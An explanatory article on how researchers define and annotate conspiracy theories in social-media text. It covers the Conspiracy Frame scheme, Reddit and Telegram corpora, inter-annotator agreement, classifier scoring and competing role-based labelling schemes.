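# Defining conspiracy theories as an out-group's harmful plan: annotation rules and scholarly disputes

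## What a definition has to do when people label texts

A conspiracy theory explains an event or a state of affairs by the secret actions of a group. Psychologists, political scientists and philosophers disagree about whether the plot has to be harmful, whether the plotters have to be powerful, and whether a theory that proves true still counts. This disagreement became a practical problem when computer scientists began collecting conspiracy theories from social media in bulk and training software to recognise them, because someone had to decide, post by post, which texts to count. One answer is a structural definition, which identifies conspiracy theories by the parts of their narrative, regardless of topic, truth or evidence. The fullest example is the Conspiracy Frame, which Campana Piva, Ashraf and colleagues introduced in *Conspiracy Frame* (2026). Its five elements are a plan, its secrecy,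 a group to blame, a group of victims and a call to action.

### Conspiracy, theory, belief and disposition

A conspiracy is an actual secret arrangement between two or more people to do something wrongful or harmful, such as Watergate. Dictionary definitions are broader and, as Douglas and Sutton observe in *What Are Conspiracy Theories?* (2023), also cover friends planning a surprise birthday party. Douglas, Uscinski and colleagues use a narrower definition in *Understanding Conspiracy Theories* (2019), which requires powerful actors and excludes ordinary crime such as a plan to rob a corner shop.

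A conspiracy theory is a claim or narrative that explains events by a conspiracy. Douglas and colleagues describe it as an allegation, which may be true or false. One event can have many conspiracy theories. Different theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001 accuse the Bush administration, the Saudi government, corporations and the financial industry.

Conspiracy belief is a person's acceptance of a particular conspiracy theory, and pollsters measure it by asking people. Before the 2016 British referendum on European Union membership, about 46% of those who intended to vote to leave believed that the vote would be rigged.

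People who believe particular conspiracy theories may also have a general disposition to suspect conspiracies, which psychologists often call conspiracy mentality. They measure it by asking about secret plots in general rather than particular events. In *The common factor of conspiracy mentality*, Smallpage, Jensen and Askew (2026) explain why the two kinds of question can measure different things. Someone who agrees that an election was stolen may be generally suspicious, or may just support the losing party. The researchers reanalysed a representative American sample's answers to four short questionnaires and found that one common factor accounted for most of the variance. Two of the questionnaires also measured something else. One of these includes an item about hidden evidence of alien contact, and its scores partly tracked belief in the paranormal.

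People who label texts see a post but don't know whether its writer believes it, since the writer may have posted it for money or political advantage. Labelers can still judge whether the text endorses the theory, as opposed to reporting it, asking about it or debunking it.

### Why computational studies need a definition

Researchers building a corpus, or collection, of conspiracy texts need a rule for which texts to include. That rule also affects any estimate of how common conspiracy theories are. In *Classifying Conspiratorial Narratives At Scale*, Diab, Nefriana and Lin (2024) ran a classifier on posts from Reddit's largest conspiracy forums, and it labeled only about a third of them as conspiracy theories. A looser rule would have produced a higher share from the same posts.

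Douglas and Sutton complain that psychologists have often chosen questionnaire items without an explicit definition in mind. Their example is a statement that calls the coronavirus a scare tactic to prevent Brexit but names no conspiring group. They think such inconsistent measurement helps explain why studies contradict one another on basic questions, such as whether a lack of personal control makes people more conspiratorial.

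Detectors learn the rule from their training data. *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (Macko, 2026) describes an entry in the conspiracy task at SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions. Macko fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-32B to decide whether a Reddit comment expresses a conspiracy belief. Because labelled comments were scarce, he added altered copies of them and used self-training, in which a model's own labels on new texts become further training material. Both methods can repeat a quirk in the original human labels across many more training examples.

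A definition has to meet the strictest demands when a label has consequences for the person who wrote the text. *What's the Harm?*, an essay on American free-speech law, argues that the state may restrict conspiracy theories only if it can classify ideas as such with minimal error and show that they cause dangerous behaviour, and that it can do neither. According to the essay, courts could probably decide whether a claim alleges a conspiracy, but would have more trouble deciding how false or unsupported the claim must be. For example, the administration of Chris Christie, then governor of New Jersey, dismissed accusations of wrongdoing in the "Bridgegate" affair as conspiracy theories, but evidence for many of them came out later. With a structural definition, annotators do not have to judge whether a claim is true, but they may give a correct accusation and a baseless one the same label.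 This is a smaller problem for a linguist than for a moderator who deletes posts.

### Choosing texts by source, by keyword or by content

The easiest method is to label texts by source, counting everything from a conspiracy website or forum as conspiratorial, so that nobody has to read the texts. The conspiracy documents in LOCO, an 88-million-word corpus, were chosen this way from a list of websites. But people on conspiracy forums also argue against conspiracy theories, ask sincere questions and grumble about the forum. When Diab and colleagues had people read 750 randomly chosen posts from three such forums on Reddit, only 248 (33%) qualified as conspiratorial, so labeling by forum would have mislabeled about two-thirds of the posts.

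Researchers can also select texts by keyword, searching for words associated with a theory. One study of QAnon, the American movement built around supposed leaks from a government insider, searched Facebook with 14 core terms and 40 broader ones. Keyword searches find relevant material far outside the obvious forums, but they miss theories whose vocabulary the researchers did not anticipate, and they return journalists' posts along with believers'. The choice of comparison texts also matters. *Are You Serious?* (Hemm, Kübler and colleagues, 2024) describes a project at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that used search terms to gather conspiracy posts about alien visitation, vaccine dangers and the origins of COVID-19, and took its "normal" posts from topics such as sports, movies and holidays. A classifier could do well on that material just by recognizing the topic of each post.

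The remaining method labels a text by what it says. Diab and colleagues define a conspiracy theory as a narrative that accuses an agent of acting in pursuit of a secret and malevolent objective. To label Reddit posts, they turned this definition into a two-part test. The main point of the post must be a known conspiracy theory or suggest a secret plan, and the post must show some support for it. Because someone has to read every post, the hand-labelled set contains only 750 posts, while the forums contain more than a million.

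In practice, researchers combine the methods. Diab and colleagues sampled from conspiracy forums, so their figure of one third describes those forums and is weak evidence about Reddit in general. They also gave their annotators a list of familiar theories, because many posts allude to a theory without spelling it out. A post that urges readers to look out for chemtrails (the supposed release of chemicals from aircraft) over Britain and adds that something is being hidden counts as a conspiracy theory under their rules, though it names no culprit or purpose. Annotators use their knowledge of the topic to fill in what the wording leaves out.

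### From guidelines to a final label

Annotation means adding labels to texts by hand according to written rules. Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus*, describe the usual steps. Researchers draft guidelines that define each category. At least two experts then label a sample of perhaps 40 to 50 documents without seeing each other's answers. The team measures how much the experts agree, discusses their disagreements, rewrites the guidelines and repeats the exercise. Two rounds are usually enough. Annotators label the whole collection only after these rounds.

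Annotators can label a whole document, a sentence or a span, meaning a stretch of words that they mark. The spans marked in a text do not settle its document label, as the data for the SemEval task show. Annotators marked actors, actions, victims, effects and evidence in more than 4,100 Reddit texts and also judged each text as a whole. *UCSC NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (2026) quotes one about Germany upsetting other EU states by securing an outsized share of the common vaccine supply. Annotators labelled it non-conspiratorial, although it has an actor, an action and a victim. Two annotators can also see the same thing in a text and disagree about where it begins and ends. In *ConspirED* (2025), a dataset of passages marked for the habits of thought typical of conspiracy theories, one annotator consistently marked longer spans than the other.

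Guidelines are most useful in awkward cases. Diab and colleagues told their annotators to treat a rhetorical question as support for a theory but a sincere one as an inquiry, and not to mistake anger about a controversial policy for a conspiracy theory. If a post mentioned a theory but the writer's support was highly ambiguous, annotators were to answer no. Boudoua and colleagues prefer to offer an "I don't know" option, so that annotators don't have to force an unclear document into a category. This choice affects the results. In the SemEval data, which include a "Can't tell" label, 18.1% of the texts were labelled "Can't tell", 35.3% "Yes" and 46.6% "No". If ambiguous texts had counted as "No", nearly two thirds of the collection would have been non-conspiratorial.

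The next step, adjudication, turns several people's answers into one final label. A majority vote is a simple way to do this, but Diab and colleagues preferred discussion until everyone agreed. Five trained annotators labelled 50 posts separately and met to settle their differences. They then split into two groups for two rounds of 100 posts, and each group agreed on its labels before the researchers compared the groups. The two annotators whose earlier answers had come closest to the consensus labelled the last 500 posts. This procedure gives each post a single label, but annotators who disagree with the consensus have less say as the work goes on. Hemm and colleagues worry that rigid instructions lead annotators to guess what the experimenters want, and would keep the range of answers instead of a single correct one.

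### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of texts to which two annotators gave the same label. It flatters them, because two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreements and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Suppose Anna and Ben label 100 posts.

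| | Ben: yes | Ben: no |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: yes | 20 | 10 |
| Anna: no | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 posts, so pₒ is 0.80. Each says "yes" to 30% of the posts. By chance they would both say "yes" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases and both say "no" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which makes pₑ 0.58. Kappa is therefore 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

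Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, corrected for chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha do the same for larger groups, and alpha also works when some annotators skipped some texts. The correction can be sizeable. In *SPOT* (2025), a study of French Facebook comments, annotators gave the same label to about 91% of a sample, but alpha was about 0.80.

Conventions differ on how much agreement between annotators is enough. On one common scale, agreement above 0.61 counts as substantial and above 0.81 as almost perfect. Boudoua and colleagues describe 0.6 as acceptable but give 0.8 as the generally recommended minimum. In Diab and colleagues' pilot round, the five annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, with individual pairs ranging from 0.35 to 0.80. The later rounds gave 0.65 and 0.74, but those figures compare two groups that had already discussed their answers,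 so they do not show that agreement between individual annotators improved by that much.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly all the texts belong in one category. If Anna and Ben each say "yes" to 95 posts out of 100 and agree on 90, their kappa is slightly below zero, because they would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance. Hemm and colleagues met this problem when experts labelled a small sample drawn entirely from conspiracy websites. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was.

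### Scoring a classifier

Once a corpus has final labels, researchers can test a classifier against them. Take 100 posts, of which 30 carry the label "conspiracy theory". The classifier flags 40 posts, and 24 of those are among the 30. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are right, 24 / 40 = 0.60. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier found, 24 / 30 = 0.80. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

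F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.80 / 1.40 ≈ 0.69

Plain accuracy would mislead here, since a program that never flagged anything would be right about 70 posts out of 100 while finding no conspiracy theories. F1 can mislead when a program flags too much. One of the models that Diab and colleagues tested marked every post as a conspiracy theory. Its recall was perfect, its precision was 35%, and its F1 of 0.519 beat that of a decision tree (0.497) that did distinguish between posts. An F1 score of around 0.5 on such data may therefore reflect no skill. And since the software is scored against human labels, even a perfect score would show only that it reproduces the annotators' judgments, whatever definition they used.

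### Four positions on the definition

Under the structural definition, a text conveys a conspiracy theory if it has the right narrative parts. For Campana Piva and colleagues, these include at least an identifiable plan that is the fault of one group and harms another. Social scientists tend to add conditions about the plot's place in public life. Douglas and Sutton, for example, define a conspiracy theory as a belief, true or false, in secret coordination that concerns the public but is not public knowledge. Under the minimal definition, which *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?* discusses under the name "neutral", any explanation that cites a conspiracy is a conspiracy theory. Its defenders accept that every historically literate person then believes a great many conspiracy theories. Under the defect definition, a conspiracy theory is by its nature poorly supported, resistant to evidence or otherwise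 faulty. *Rethinking Conspiracy Theories* calls this view generalism and sets out to criticise it.

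## The Conspiracy Frame: a plan, two groups, secrecy and a call to action

The main argument for a structural definition is that conspiracy theories keep their form when their topic changes. Nationalist politicians in nineteenth-century France compared the country's low birth rate with East Asia's high ones, and a fear of mass Asian migration followed. Before the Second World War, antisemites alleged a Jewish plot to destroy Europe through racial mixing. Renaud Camus's book *The Great Replacement* (2011) cast Muslims and other migrants as the replacements. Piva (2025), the first author of the Conspiracy Frame study, traces this history in a talk for the Nanjing Normal University Semiotics Symposium. The theories all allege that someone is deliberately bringing about the end of the native population.

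Researchers in semiotics, the study of signs and how they carry meaning, have also noticed that conspiracy theories portray different villains in similar ways. *Semiotic Approaches to Conspiracy Theories* (Leone, Madison and Ventsel, 2020) gives a Russian example. The "Chechen terrorist", the "Georgian nationalist", the "Estonian fascist" and the "American imperialist" have little in common, but Russian portrayals of them are suspiciously alike.

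Most collections of conspiracy texts cover COVID-19, vaccines or other health topics, and they usually label whole texts, as Campana Piva and colleagues point out. Software trained on these collections may learn the vocabulary of vaccine theories and then fail on a theory about schools. A label for a whole text doesn't record who accuses whom of what, which researchers need to know to tell a conspiracy theory from propaganda or other disinformation. Structural labels record this, but the study's tests gave less clear evidence that they help software recognise new cases.

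### The definition and its elements

Campana Piva and colleagues define a conspiracy theory as a narrative that explains some state of affairs by a secret plan. In this narrative, a group that the narrator considers evil is carrying out the plan to hurt a group of victims, and catastrophe will follow unless someone stops the plan.

To turn this definition into labels, the researchers drew on frame semantics, which the linguist Charles Fillmore developed in the 1970s. It holds that people understand a word by thinking of the kind of situation it belongs to, which Fillmore called a frame. Nobody can understand "buy", for example, without some idea of buyers, sellers and goods. FrameNet, a database under development in Berkeley since 1997, lists frames together with their roles, or "frame elements", and the words that evoke them. It has no frame for conspiracy theories, so Piva based hers on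 the two closest she found, Collaboration and Offense.

The resulting Conspiracy Frame has five elements, two of which the researchers call core.

| Element | Status | What annotators mark | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Core | The event or action that serves the evil end | "forced vaccination" |
| Secret | Core | Wording that makes the plan seem hidden | "the Big Media is misleading" |
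| Out-group | Non-core | The enemy, "them" | "elites" |
| In-group | Non-core | The victims, "us" | "native europeans" |
| Call to action | Non-core | What people should do to avoid the catastrophe | "we must organize a protest" |

A single word can evoke a FrameNet frame. The Conspiracy Frame applies to a whole message, and its elements may be several sentences apart.

### From a message to a label

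Annotators first decide whether the message as a whole is conspiratorial, meaning that something in it indicates a plan or event that is the fault of an out-group and harms an in-group. Both groups may be implied, but annotators must be able to identify the plan. A message that contains only non-core elements does not qualify. The guideline specifically mentions the call to action, so a message that only urges people to protest is not a conspiracy theory.

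If the answer is yes, the annotator marks the spans that correspond to the five elements. If it is no, the annotator marks no spans and records only whether the message contains a statement that someone could use as "proof" of a conspiratorial plan.

The extra question is useful because many messages that circulate among conspiracy theorists contain no theory. In *Knowledge Goes Pop*, a book about gossip, conspiracy theories and other popular knowledge, Birchall (2006) describes what people posted online after Princess Diana died in a car crash in 1997. Many posts only pointed out contradictions in the news coverage. One noted that an eyewitness had seen a blonde woman stumble out of the car, while another report described her as unconscious. A post like this names no plan and blames nobody, so it falls short of the threshold, but a believer could cite it as evidence of a cover-up. An accurate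 news report could get the same answer, since the question is about how someone might use a statement, not what its writer believes.

The first sample message in the guideline shows how the whole procedure works. It alleges that the authorities are forcing vaccination on people to profit from them and control them, with public health as a pretext, and it calls for resistance. An annotator could go through it as follows:

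1. Look for a plan. The action is forced vaccination, and its purpose is profit and control.
2. Look for someone to blame. The message names "the authorities".
3. Look for someone harmed. The message names "the population". It now meets the threshold, and the annotator answers yes.
4. Mark the plan. The span covers the words about forced vaccination and probably also those about profit and control, since the guideline counts both the action and its ultimate objective as part of the plan.
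5. Mark "under the guise of public health" as the secret.
6. Mark "authorities" as the out-group and "the population" as the in-group.
7. Mark the final sentence, which urges readers to stand against the oppression, as the call to action.

The message would still count as conspiratorial without most of these parts. It would qualify without its final sentence, and also without the words about public health, although nothing in it would then suggest secrecy. Removing the words about profit and control too would leave only a complaint about compulsory vaccination, which people can make without suspecting a plot. Read literally, the threshold still covers this complaint, because it describes a harmful event as the authorities' fault.

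### Where the rules conflict

The guideline ends with a rule that a conspiratorial text must contain a plan, a secret or both, which conflicts with the earlier rule that the plan must be identifiable. One of the study's examples of secrecy is a claim that "they" are silencing people who tell the truth. A message containing only this claim would have secrecy and an out-group, but it wouldn't reveal what "they" are trying to hide. An annotator who followed the earlier rule would probably not label it conspiratorial, while one who followed the final rule would. Campana Piva and colleagues' instructions for language models also contain both rules.

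The rules could be consistent if the final one concerns only the marking of spans. A plan could then be clear from the context without any particular words expressing it, and the annotator would mark only the secret. But the guideline allows only the groups, not the plan, to be implied.

The core elements also don't match the threshold. Secrecy is a core element and part of the definition, but the threshold does not mention it, so a publicly announced government policy can count as a plan. The two groups are non-core, yet no message can meet the threshold without someone to blame and someone who is harmed. Presumably the researchers mean that a conspiracy theory always involves both groups but need not name them, which makes sense for short messages to regular readers, who know who "they" are.

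"Non-core" is a confusing name for such an element. In FrameNet, a core element is one the situation requires, even when the sentence omits it. For example, "The house sold quickly" implies a seller without mentioning one. By that standard, the plotters and the victims would both be core, but the call to action would not. Campana Piva and colleagues argue that an in-group exists only in relation to an out-group, but their rules let annotators mark either one alone.

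The description of the plan is also circular. It includes the statement that the plan "is conspiratorial", but annotators are supposed to look for a plan to decide whether a text is conspiratorial. The description therefore doesn't help them decide whether an immigration policy, for example, counts as a plan or just as a policy.

### The Telegram corpus

Campana Piva and colleagues used the scheme to build a corpus called Con.Fra. from messages on Telegram, a messaging service where channel owners can broadcast to large numbers of subscribers. They started with 11,618 channels, drawn from an existing list of conspiracy channels. They chose a varied selection of these, ranked it by number of subscribers and kept the top 35. They then gathered all the messages these channels published in 2023 and 2024, and annotated 2,077 of them for the corpus. The corpus therefore reflects what large channels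 post and provides little evidence about small groups or private conversations.

The annotators were 13 master's and doctoral students from various fields who volunteered for a workshop that began with an introduction to the theory. This was probably the workshop that Piva announced for October and November 2025 in Turin, which she and a co-author of the study were to teach under Leone's supervision. If so, the annotators learned the definition from people who had helped develop it. People with only the written guideline might apply it differently.

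Each student received three batches of 100 messages, and each batch contained 20 messages from each of five groups. Thirteen students labelling 300 messages each would produce 3,900 judgments, slightly fewer than two per message. Unless other people also labelled messages, some messages must have had only one reader.

According to the study, 20.63% of the messages were conspiratorial and 77.00% were not. Campana Piva and colleagues do not explain the remaining 2.37%, which would be about 49 messages. Annotators must have disagreed on more messages than that, because agreement was only moderate. With labels in these proportions, the mean kappa of 0.41 implies disagreement on about one message in five. The remainder may consist of missing answers. No whole number of the 2,077 messages gives 20.63%, since 428 would be 20.61% and 429 would be 20.65%, so the researchers may have counted individual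 judgments instead. They don't describe how they settled disagreements, but they have released each annotator's labels, so other researchers can apply their own rule.

Whatever the exact count, most messages from these channels were not conspiratorial under the scheme. The proportion that qualified was below the one-third of messages that Diab and colleagues found on Reddit's conspiracy forums. The difference could come from the platforms or from the annotation rules. Campana Piva and colleagues also collected 500 messages from other Telegram channels to test language models.

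After the annotation, the researchers used FrameNet to look for patterns in the words of the plan and secret spans. A program reduced each word to its dictionary form and looked up the frame it evokes, such as Killing for "genocide". The researchers left out very general verbs such as "be" and "make" and dropped the rarest frames, which left 54 frames with 2,526 occurrences in total. FrameNet's frames for carrying out a plan and for secrecy were not among the ten most common, even though the words came from spans marked as plan or secret.

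The most common frame was Statement, which is evoked by words such as "tell", "report" and "declare". Campana Piva and colleagues interpret this as a sign that conspiracy theories treat mainstream statements as inherently misleading. They may be right, but any channel that comments on the news will use such words often. Comparing these messages with the non-conspiratorial ones could help settle the matter, but annotators marked no spans in the latter. The corpus therefore cannot be used to measure how often ordinary messages blame an out-group or call for action. The SemEval data are more useful for this because annotators also marked actors and victims in non-conspiratorial texts.

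Matching single words also produces some errors. In one message, annotators marked the phrase "buy into" as the secret, and the program assigned it to the frame for commercial purchases. The researchers checked the mapping by hand but acknowledge that their method cannot resolve every such ambiguity.

### What the scheme took from semiotics

Campana Piva and colleagues say they derived their definition from the work of Birchall and of Leone and colleagues. Birchall's own working definition is shorter and describes a conspiracy theory as a narrative that tries to explain events as the result of a group working in secret "to a nefarious end". It does not include a group of victims, an approaching catastrophe or a call to action.

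Birchall qualifies this definition by warning that a conspiracy theory may prove correct, because conspiracies do happen, and that any distinction between conspiracy theories and investigative journalism will eventually break down. Earlier in the book, she declines to provide a checklist for deciding what counts as popular knowledge. The Conspiracy Frame is consistent with the first warning, since annotators do not judge whether a claim is true. But a labelling scheme is a checklist, and it has to make the kind of distinction that Birchall thinks will break down.

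Birchall argues that the idea of a cover-up allowed the Diana theorists to see themselves as a radical "us" facing a corrupt "them". Her "us" are the people who have seen through the deception, whereas the in-group in the Conspiracy Frame are the victims of the plan. In a theory that British intelligence killed Diana, the obvious victim is one woman, so an annotator would have to treat her as the in-group or decide that the plan also harms the public.

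Leone and colleagues describe the opposition between "us" and "them" as the dominant component of a conspiracy theory, the one that holds the rest together. In the Conspiracy Frame, both groups are non-core, which is the largest change between the semiotic account and the labels. The reason is practical, since a message can rely on the opposition without naming either side, and annotators can only mark words that are there.

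The call to action has a weaker basis in semiotics. Campana Piva and colleagues credit Leone and colleagues with four levels of analysis, the last of which is the call to action. But Leone and colleagues' chapter has only three: how believers interpret events, how texts represent the conspiracy, and how conspiracy theories shape a group's identity. Leone and colleagues do observe that believers regard the villains as something to detect and eradicate, and that conspiracy theories link present dangers to terrible futures. These remarks could support the catastrophe in the definition and perhaps suggest a demand for action. But the explicit argument for a call to action comes from political discourse analysis, in which a description of the world can serve as a reason to act.

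The labels leave out much of what Leone and colleagues say about interpretation, particularly how believers connect events that seem unrelated. In one study they discuss, people on the Estonian extreme right attributed low birth rates, the migrant crisis and terrorism to a single alliance of left-wing and liberal public figures, LGBTQ activists, Islamists, mainstream politicians and the media. Someone who regularly reads such material may see a post about falling birth rates as further proof of the plot. An annotator who sees the post on its own would find no plan in it and, at most, would answer yes to the extra question about supporting statements.

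Leone and colleagues leave open which tweets, memes and other short texts are complete enough to count as conspiracy theories. Under the stricter of the guideline's two rules, a text counts only if the reader can identify a plan.

In the Nanjing talk, Piva describes an earlier draft with eight categories: the enemy, victims, the in-group, the evil plan, misinformation, a glorified past, fear of the future and the danger of the present. It had no separate label for secrecy or for a call to action. Victims and the in-group later became a single element, which is why the Diana theories fit the final scheme awkwardly. The three categories about time disappeared, although calendar words were common in the spans annotators marked in the final corpus.

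In another talk, Piva also suggested a more modest use for the draft. Software could flag any text with two or three of the tags so that a human could read it more closely. False alarms matter less in such a system than in one that labels texts as conspiracy theories by itself.

Piva developed the draft on messages from one white-supremacist Telegram channel with more than 22,000 subscribers. The final corpus draws on a wider range of channels, but five of the eight sample messages in the guideline are still about race, religion or immigration. In such theories, the enemy and the victims are usually whole populations, and the narrator belongs to the threatened group. The elements of the Conspiracy Frame fit these theories well. Theories about a faked moon landing or a celebrity's death would be a harder test of whether the frame applies to other topics.

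## Other schemes that break a conspiracy theory into roles

A theory that the moon landing was faked is hard to fit into the Conspiracy Frame because it has no obvious group of victims. A simpler scheme labels only the actor, the action and the target, as in "NASA faked the landing." Samory and Mitra (2018) used such a scheme in *The Government Spies Using Our Webcams* to study nearly ten years of posts on one Reddit forum. Other researchers have added roles for goals, victims or evidence. They all look for conspiracy theories by breaking narratives into parts, but they disagree about which parts matter and whether a text that has them must be a conspiracy theory.

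### Agents, actions and targets

Samory and Mitra collected the full history of r/conspiracy from January 2008 to June 2017, about 400,000 submissions and 6 million comments, to find stories that recurred under different names. Three of their example headlines accuse the CIA of provoking fake news about Russian election hacking, the Drug Enforcement Administration of orchestrating a disinformation campaign to conceal its surveillance powers, and the FBI of fabricating a hoax about coins issued by Islamic State. The headlines share no words, but they tell much the same story, in which a government agency manipulates what the public knows.

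The method has three steps:

1. A program analyses the grammar of each sentence and extracts an agent, an action and a target. The headlines become (CIA, provokes, fake news), (DEA, orchestrates, disinformation campaign) and (FBI, fabricates, hoax).
2. The program represents the words as numbers that reflect their meanings, and groups triplets that are close in meaning.
3. The researchers interpret each group as a "narrative-motif". All three headlines belong to the motif "governmental agency–controls–communications".

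Samory and Mitra found 12 motifs and sorted the discussions into 33 topics. A single topic could involve several motifs. For example, the FBI story and a claim that the United States was defending Islamic State are both about Islamic terrorism, but the first has a disinformation motif and the second a covert warfare motif. They borrowed the idea of motifs from folklorists, who index tales by their recurring characters, objects and events to keep track of many versions of the same story, such as the more than a thousand versions of Cinderella.

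"Target" covers the goal, the outcome or the victim of the plot. This breadth lets the scheme include theories such as a faked moon landing, but it also puts aims and victims under the same label. The target is the genocide in "the elites are planning a genocide" and the children in "the elites are poisoning children". The Conspiracy Frame would label the genocide as part of the plan and the children as the in-group.

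The triplets also leave out secrecy, although 14 of the 18 scholarly definitions of a conspiracy theory or conspiracy belief that Samory and Mitra list describe the plot or the plotters as secret, covert or hidden. A triplet can't show that a sentence is conspiratorial, because "the FBI arrests a suspect" also has an agent, an action and a target. Samory and Mitra relied on the forum for that, so their motifs describe what people discussed on r/conspiracy, including in posts that argued against a theory.

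Triplets are also useful for analyzing texts that researchers have selected in some other way. In *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media*, Cheng, Quelle and Hale (2026) searched Twitter posts about COVID-19 for keywords taken from fact-checking articles, then used a language model to remove irrelevant posts, leaving 446,829. After grouping the posts into claims, they found that claims lasted longer if their actors, actions or targets changed. One example is the theory that the virus came from a laboratory, which was in Wuhan in early versions and in Winnipeg or at Fort Detrick in the United States in later ones. They call this a change of target, but another analyst might well call the laboratory the actor, since it is the accused party in each version.

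### Longer lists of parts

Introne and colleagues (2020) separate several things that "target" combines. In Diab and colleagues' summary of the scheme, a conspiracy theory has events, actors, a goal, actions, consequences and a target. In a post claiming that the government made a virus for population control, the government is the actor, making the virus is the action and population control is the goal. The event is presumably the pandemic, but a reader has to infer the consequences and the target. Extra roles let researchers compare theories in more detail, but a short post is more likely to leave one out. Diab and colleagues object that matching messages against predefined patterns takes a lot of work and can miss narratives that don't match exactly.

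An older list, by Zonis and Joseph (1994), has four components: several actors join together, in a secret agreement, to achieve a hidden goal, which people perceive as unlawful or malevolent. Apart from the actors and the goal, it has little in common with the list of six. A news report about a government's response to a flood could fill all six of Introne and colleagues' roles, but it wouldn't fit Zonis and Joseph's list because nobody made a secret agreement. Their list doesn't require a harm or an event that needs explaining.

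The folklorist Timothy Tangherlini and his colleagues (2020) model a conspiracy theory as a story in which insiders face a threat from outsiders and look for strategies to deal with it. In the Telegram message about forced vaccination, the population would be the insiders, the authorities the outsiders, vaccination the threat and resistance the strategy. Of the roles in these older schemes, the strategy is closest to the Conspiracy Frame's call to action. It is a somewhat wider category, since people in a story can adopt a strategy without the narrator urging readers to do the same.

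Holur and colleagues (2022) focus on telling insiders from outsiders. A fixed list of villains isn't enough for this, because the police may be plotters in one post and heroes in the next. The same accusation can also be made against different culprits. Cheng and colleagues cite Tangherlini's work on Pizzagate, the false theory that prominent Democrats trafficked children through a Washington pizza restaurant. The theory's alleged culprits included Hillary Clinton, the Clinton Foundation and the restaurant's owner, James Alefantis.

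### A known theory or a secret plan

Diab and colleagues' two-part test accepts either a known theory or a secret plan because many conspiratorial posts don't mention the agent, the action and the objective in their general definition. A reference to a known theory can stand in for whatever the post doesn't spell out. The writer must also show some support, and the guidelines give examples of how to judge this:

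- **Questions.** One post asks whether Bill Gates is the real leader of the New World Order, a supposed secret world government. The guidelines treat this as a rhetorical question that may indicate support. Another asks how likely it is that "they" will force people to get vaccinated in connection with a $1,200 payment, and adds that it feels like a trap. This counts as a conspiracy theory. A request for live video from Afghanistan that doesn't come from a news organisation does not, because the writer just wants to find some.
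- **Criticism and debunking.** A sarcastic post complains that Oregon has made reading, maths and writing racist. It is hostile to the policy but endorses no conspiracy theory, so the answer is no. A post that tries to refute a theory also gets a no, however fully it describes the plot.
- **Borderline cases.** One post describes a Slovak video about COVID testing as cult-like and says it ends with "papers please". The writer may be hinting at a plan for authoritarian control or may only dislike the video. The guidelines answer no, because the support is too ambiguous.

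The rule for borderline cases lowers the count and may partly explain why so few of the 750 posts qualified. The share was low across forums, at 33% on r/conspiracy, 30% on r/conspiracy_commons and 39% on r/conspiracyundone.

Some questions are hard to classify even with these rules. One writer asked whether the financier Jeffrey Epstein had links to a government intelligence agency. The writer had seen a lot of talk about it but no actual links. The annotators did not classify the post as a conspiracy theory, but they could judge only its wording, and someone pretending to be merely curious could have written the same post.

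### PsyCoMark's five markers

The conspiracy task at SemEval 2026 is named PsyCoMark, and its organisers are Mattia Samory, Felix Soldner and Veronika Batzdorfer. PsyCoMark's *Task Overview* defines five markers:

- **Actor:** the individual or group that acts
- **Action:** what the actor is doing
- **Effect:** the consequences of the action
- **Victim:** the individual or group that suffers harm
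- **Evidence:** claims or proof that support the theory

This scheme splits the target in Samory's earlier triplets into effects and victims, and adds a label for evidence. The Conspiracy Frame has no label for evidence in conspiratorial texts, although its annotators look for possible "proof" in non-conspiratorial ones.

According to PsyCoMark's *Dataset Description*, the texts are submission statements, the summaries that Reddit users write when they post a link or a video. They come from more than 190 forums, some devoted to conspiracies and others of general interest. This makes the corpus a better test of a program than one drawn only from conspiracy channels, because not every text comes from a suspicious place. The organisers recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies.

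Most of the texts had only one annotator. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (Spanakis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3,500 comments with one annotation, 550 with two and 50 with more. Eleven annotators labelled at least 100 texts each, and the other 75 labelled fewer. Where a text had several annotations, Spanakis and colleagues used the majority label and discarded ties.

*UCSC NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 10* quotes a conspiratorial example whose writer complains that "they" want people to believe a death was a suicide when it obviously was not. The annotation marks "they" as the actor, "suicide" as an effect and "Jeffrey", presumably Epstein, as the victim. It also marks "under suicide watch" as an action, though this describes the dead man's situation, not something the plotters did. The most conspiratorial part is the claim that "they" want to mislead everyone. An annotator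 using the Conspiracy Frame could mark this as the secret, but PsyCoMark has no marker for secrecy.

This omission is surprising because one of the organisers, Batzdorfer, had included secrecy in an earlier scheme. In *Conspiracy Narratives on Voat* (2024), she used five features: actor, action, threat, pattern and secrecy. A pattern connects separate events into a whole. She based the features on the idea that people evolved to notice threats, hostile alliances and causal connections, and that conspiracy beliefs arise when people overreact to such cues. She used the language model GPT-3.5 to label the five features in 3,384 posts from Voat, a Reddit-like site that hosted conspiracy discussions banned elsewhere, and to classify whether each post was related to a conspiracy.

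Secrecy had the strongest association with the conspiracy label. Posts with this feature had about 15 times the odds of receiving the label as posts without it. The figure was about 11 for a pattern, 5 for an actor and 3 for a threat, while an action made no significant difference. Batzdorfer suggests that her instructions for marking actions may not have been clear enough. The results are suggestive at best, since GPT-3.5 assigned both the features and the overall label, and they may reflect only an association between conspiracy theories and secrecy in that model. Still, PsyCoMark kept actions and left out secrecy and patterns.

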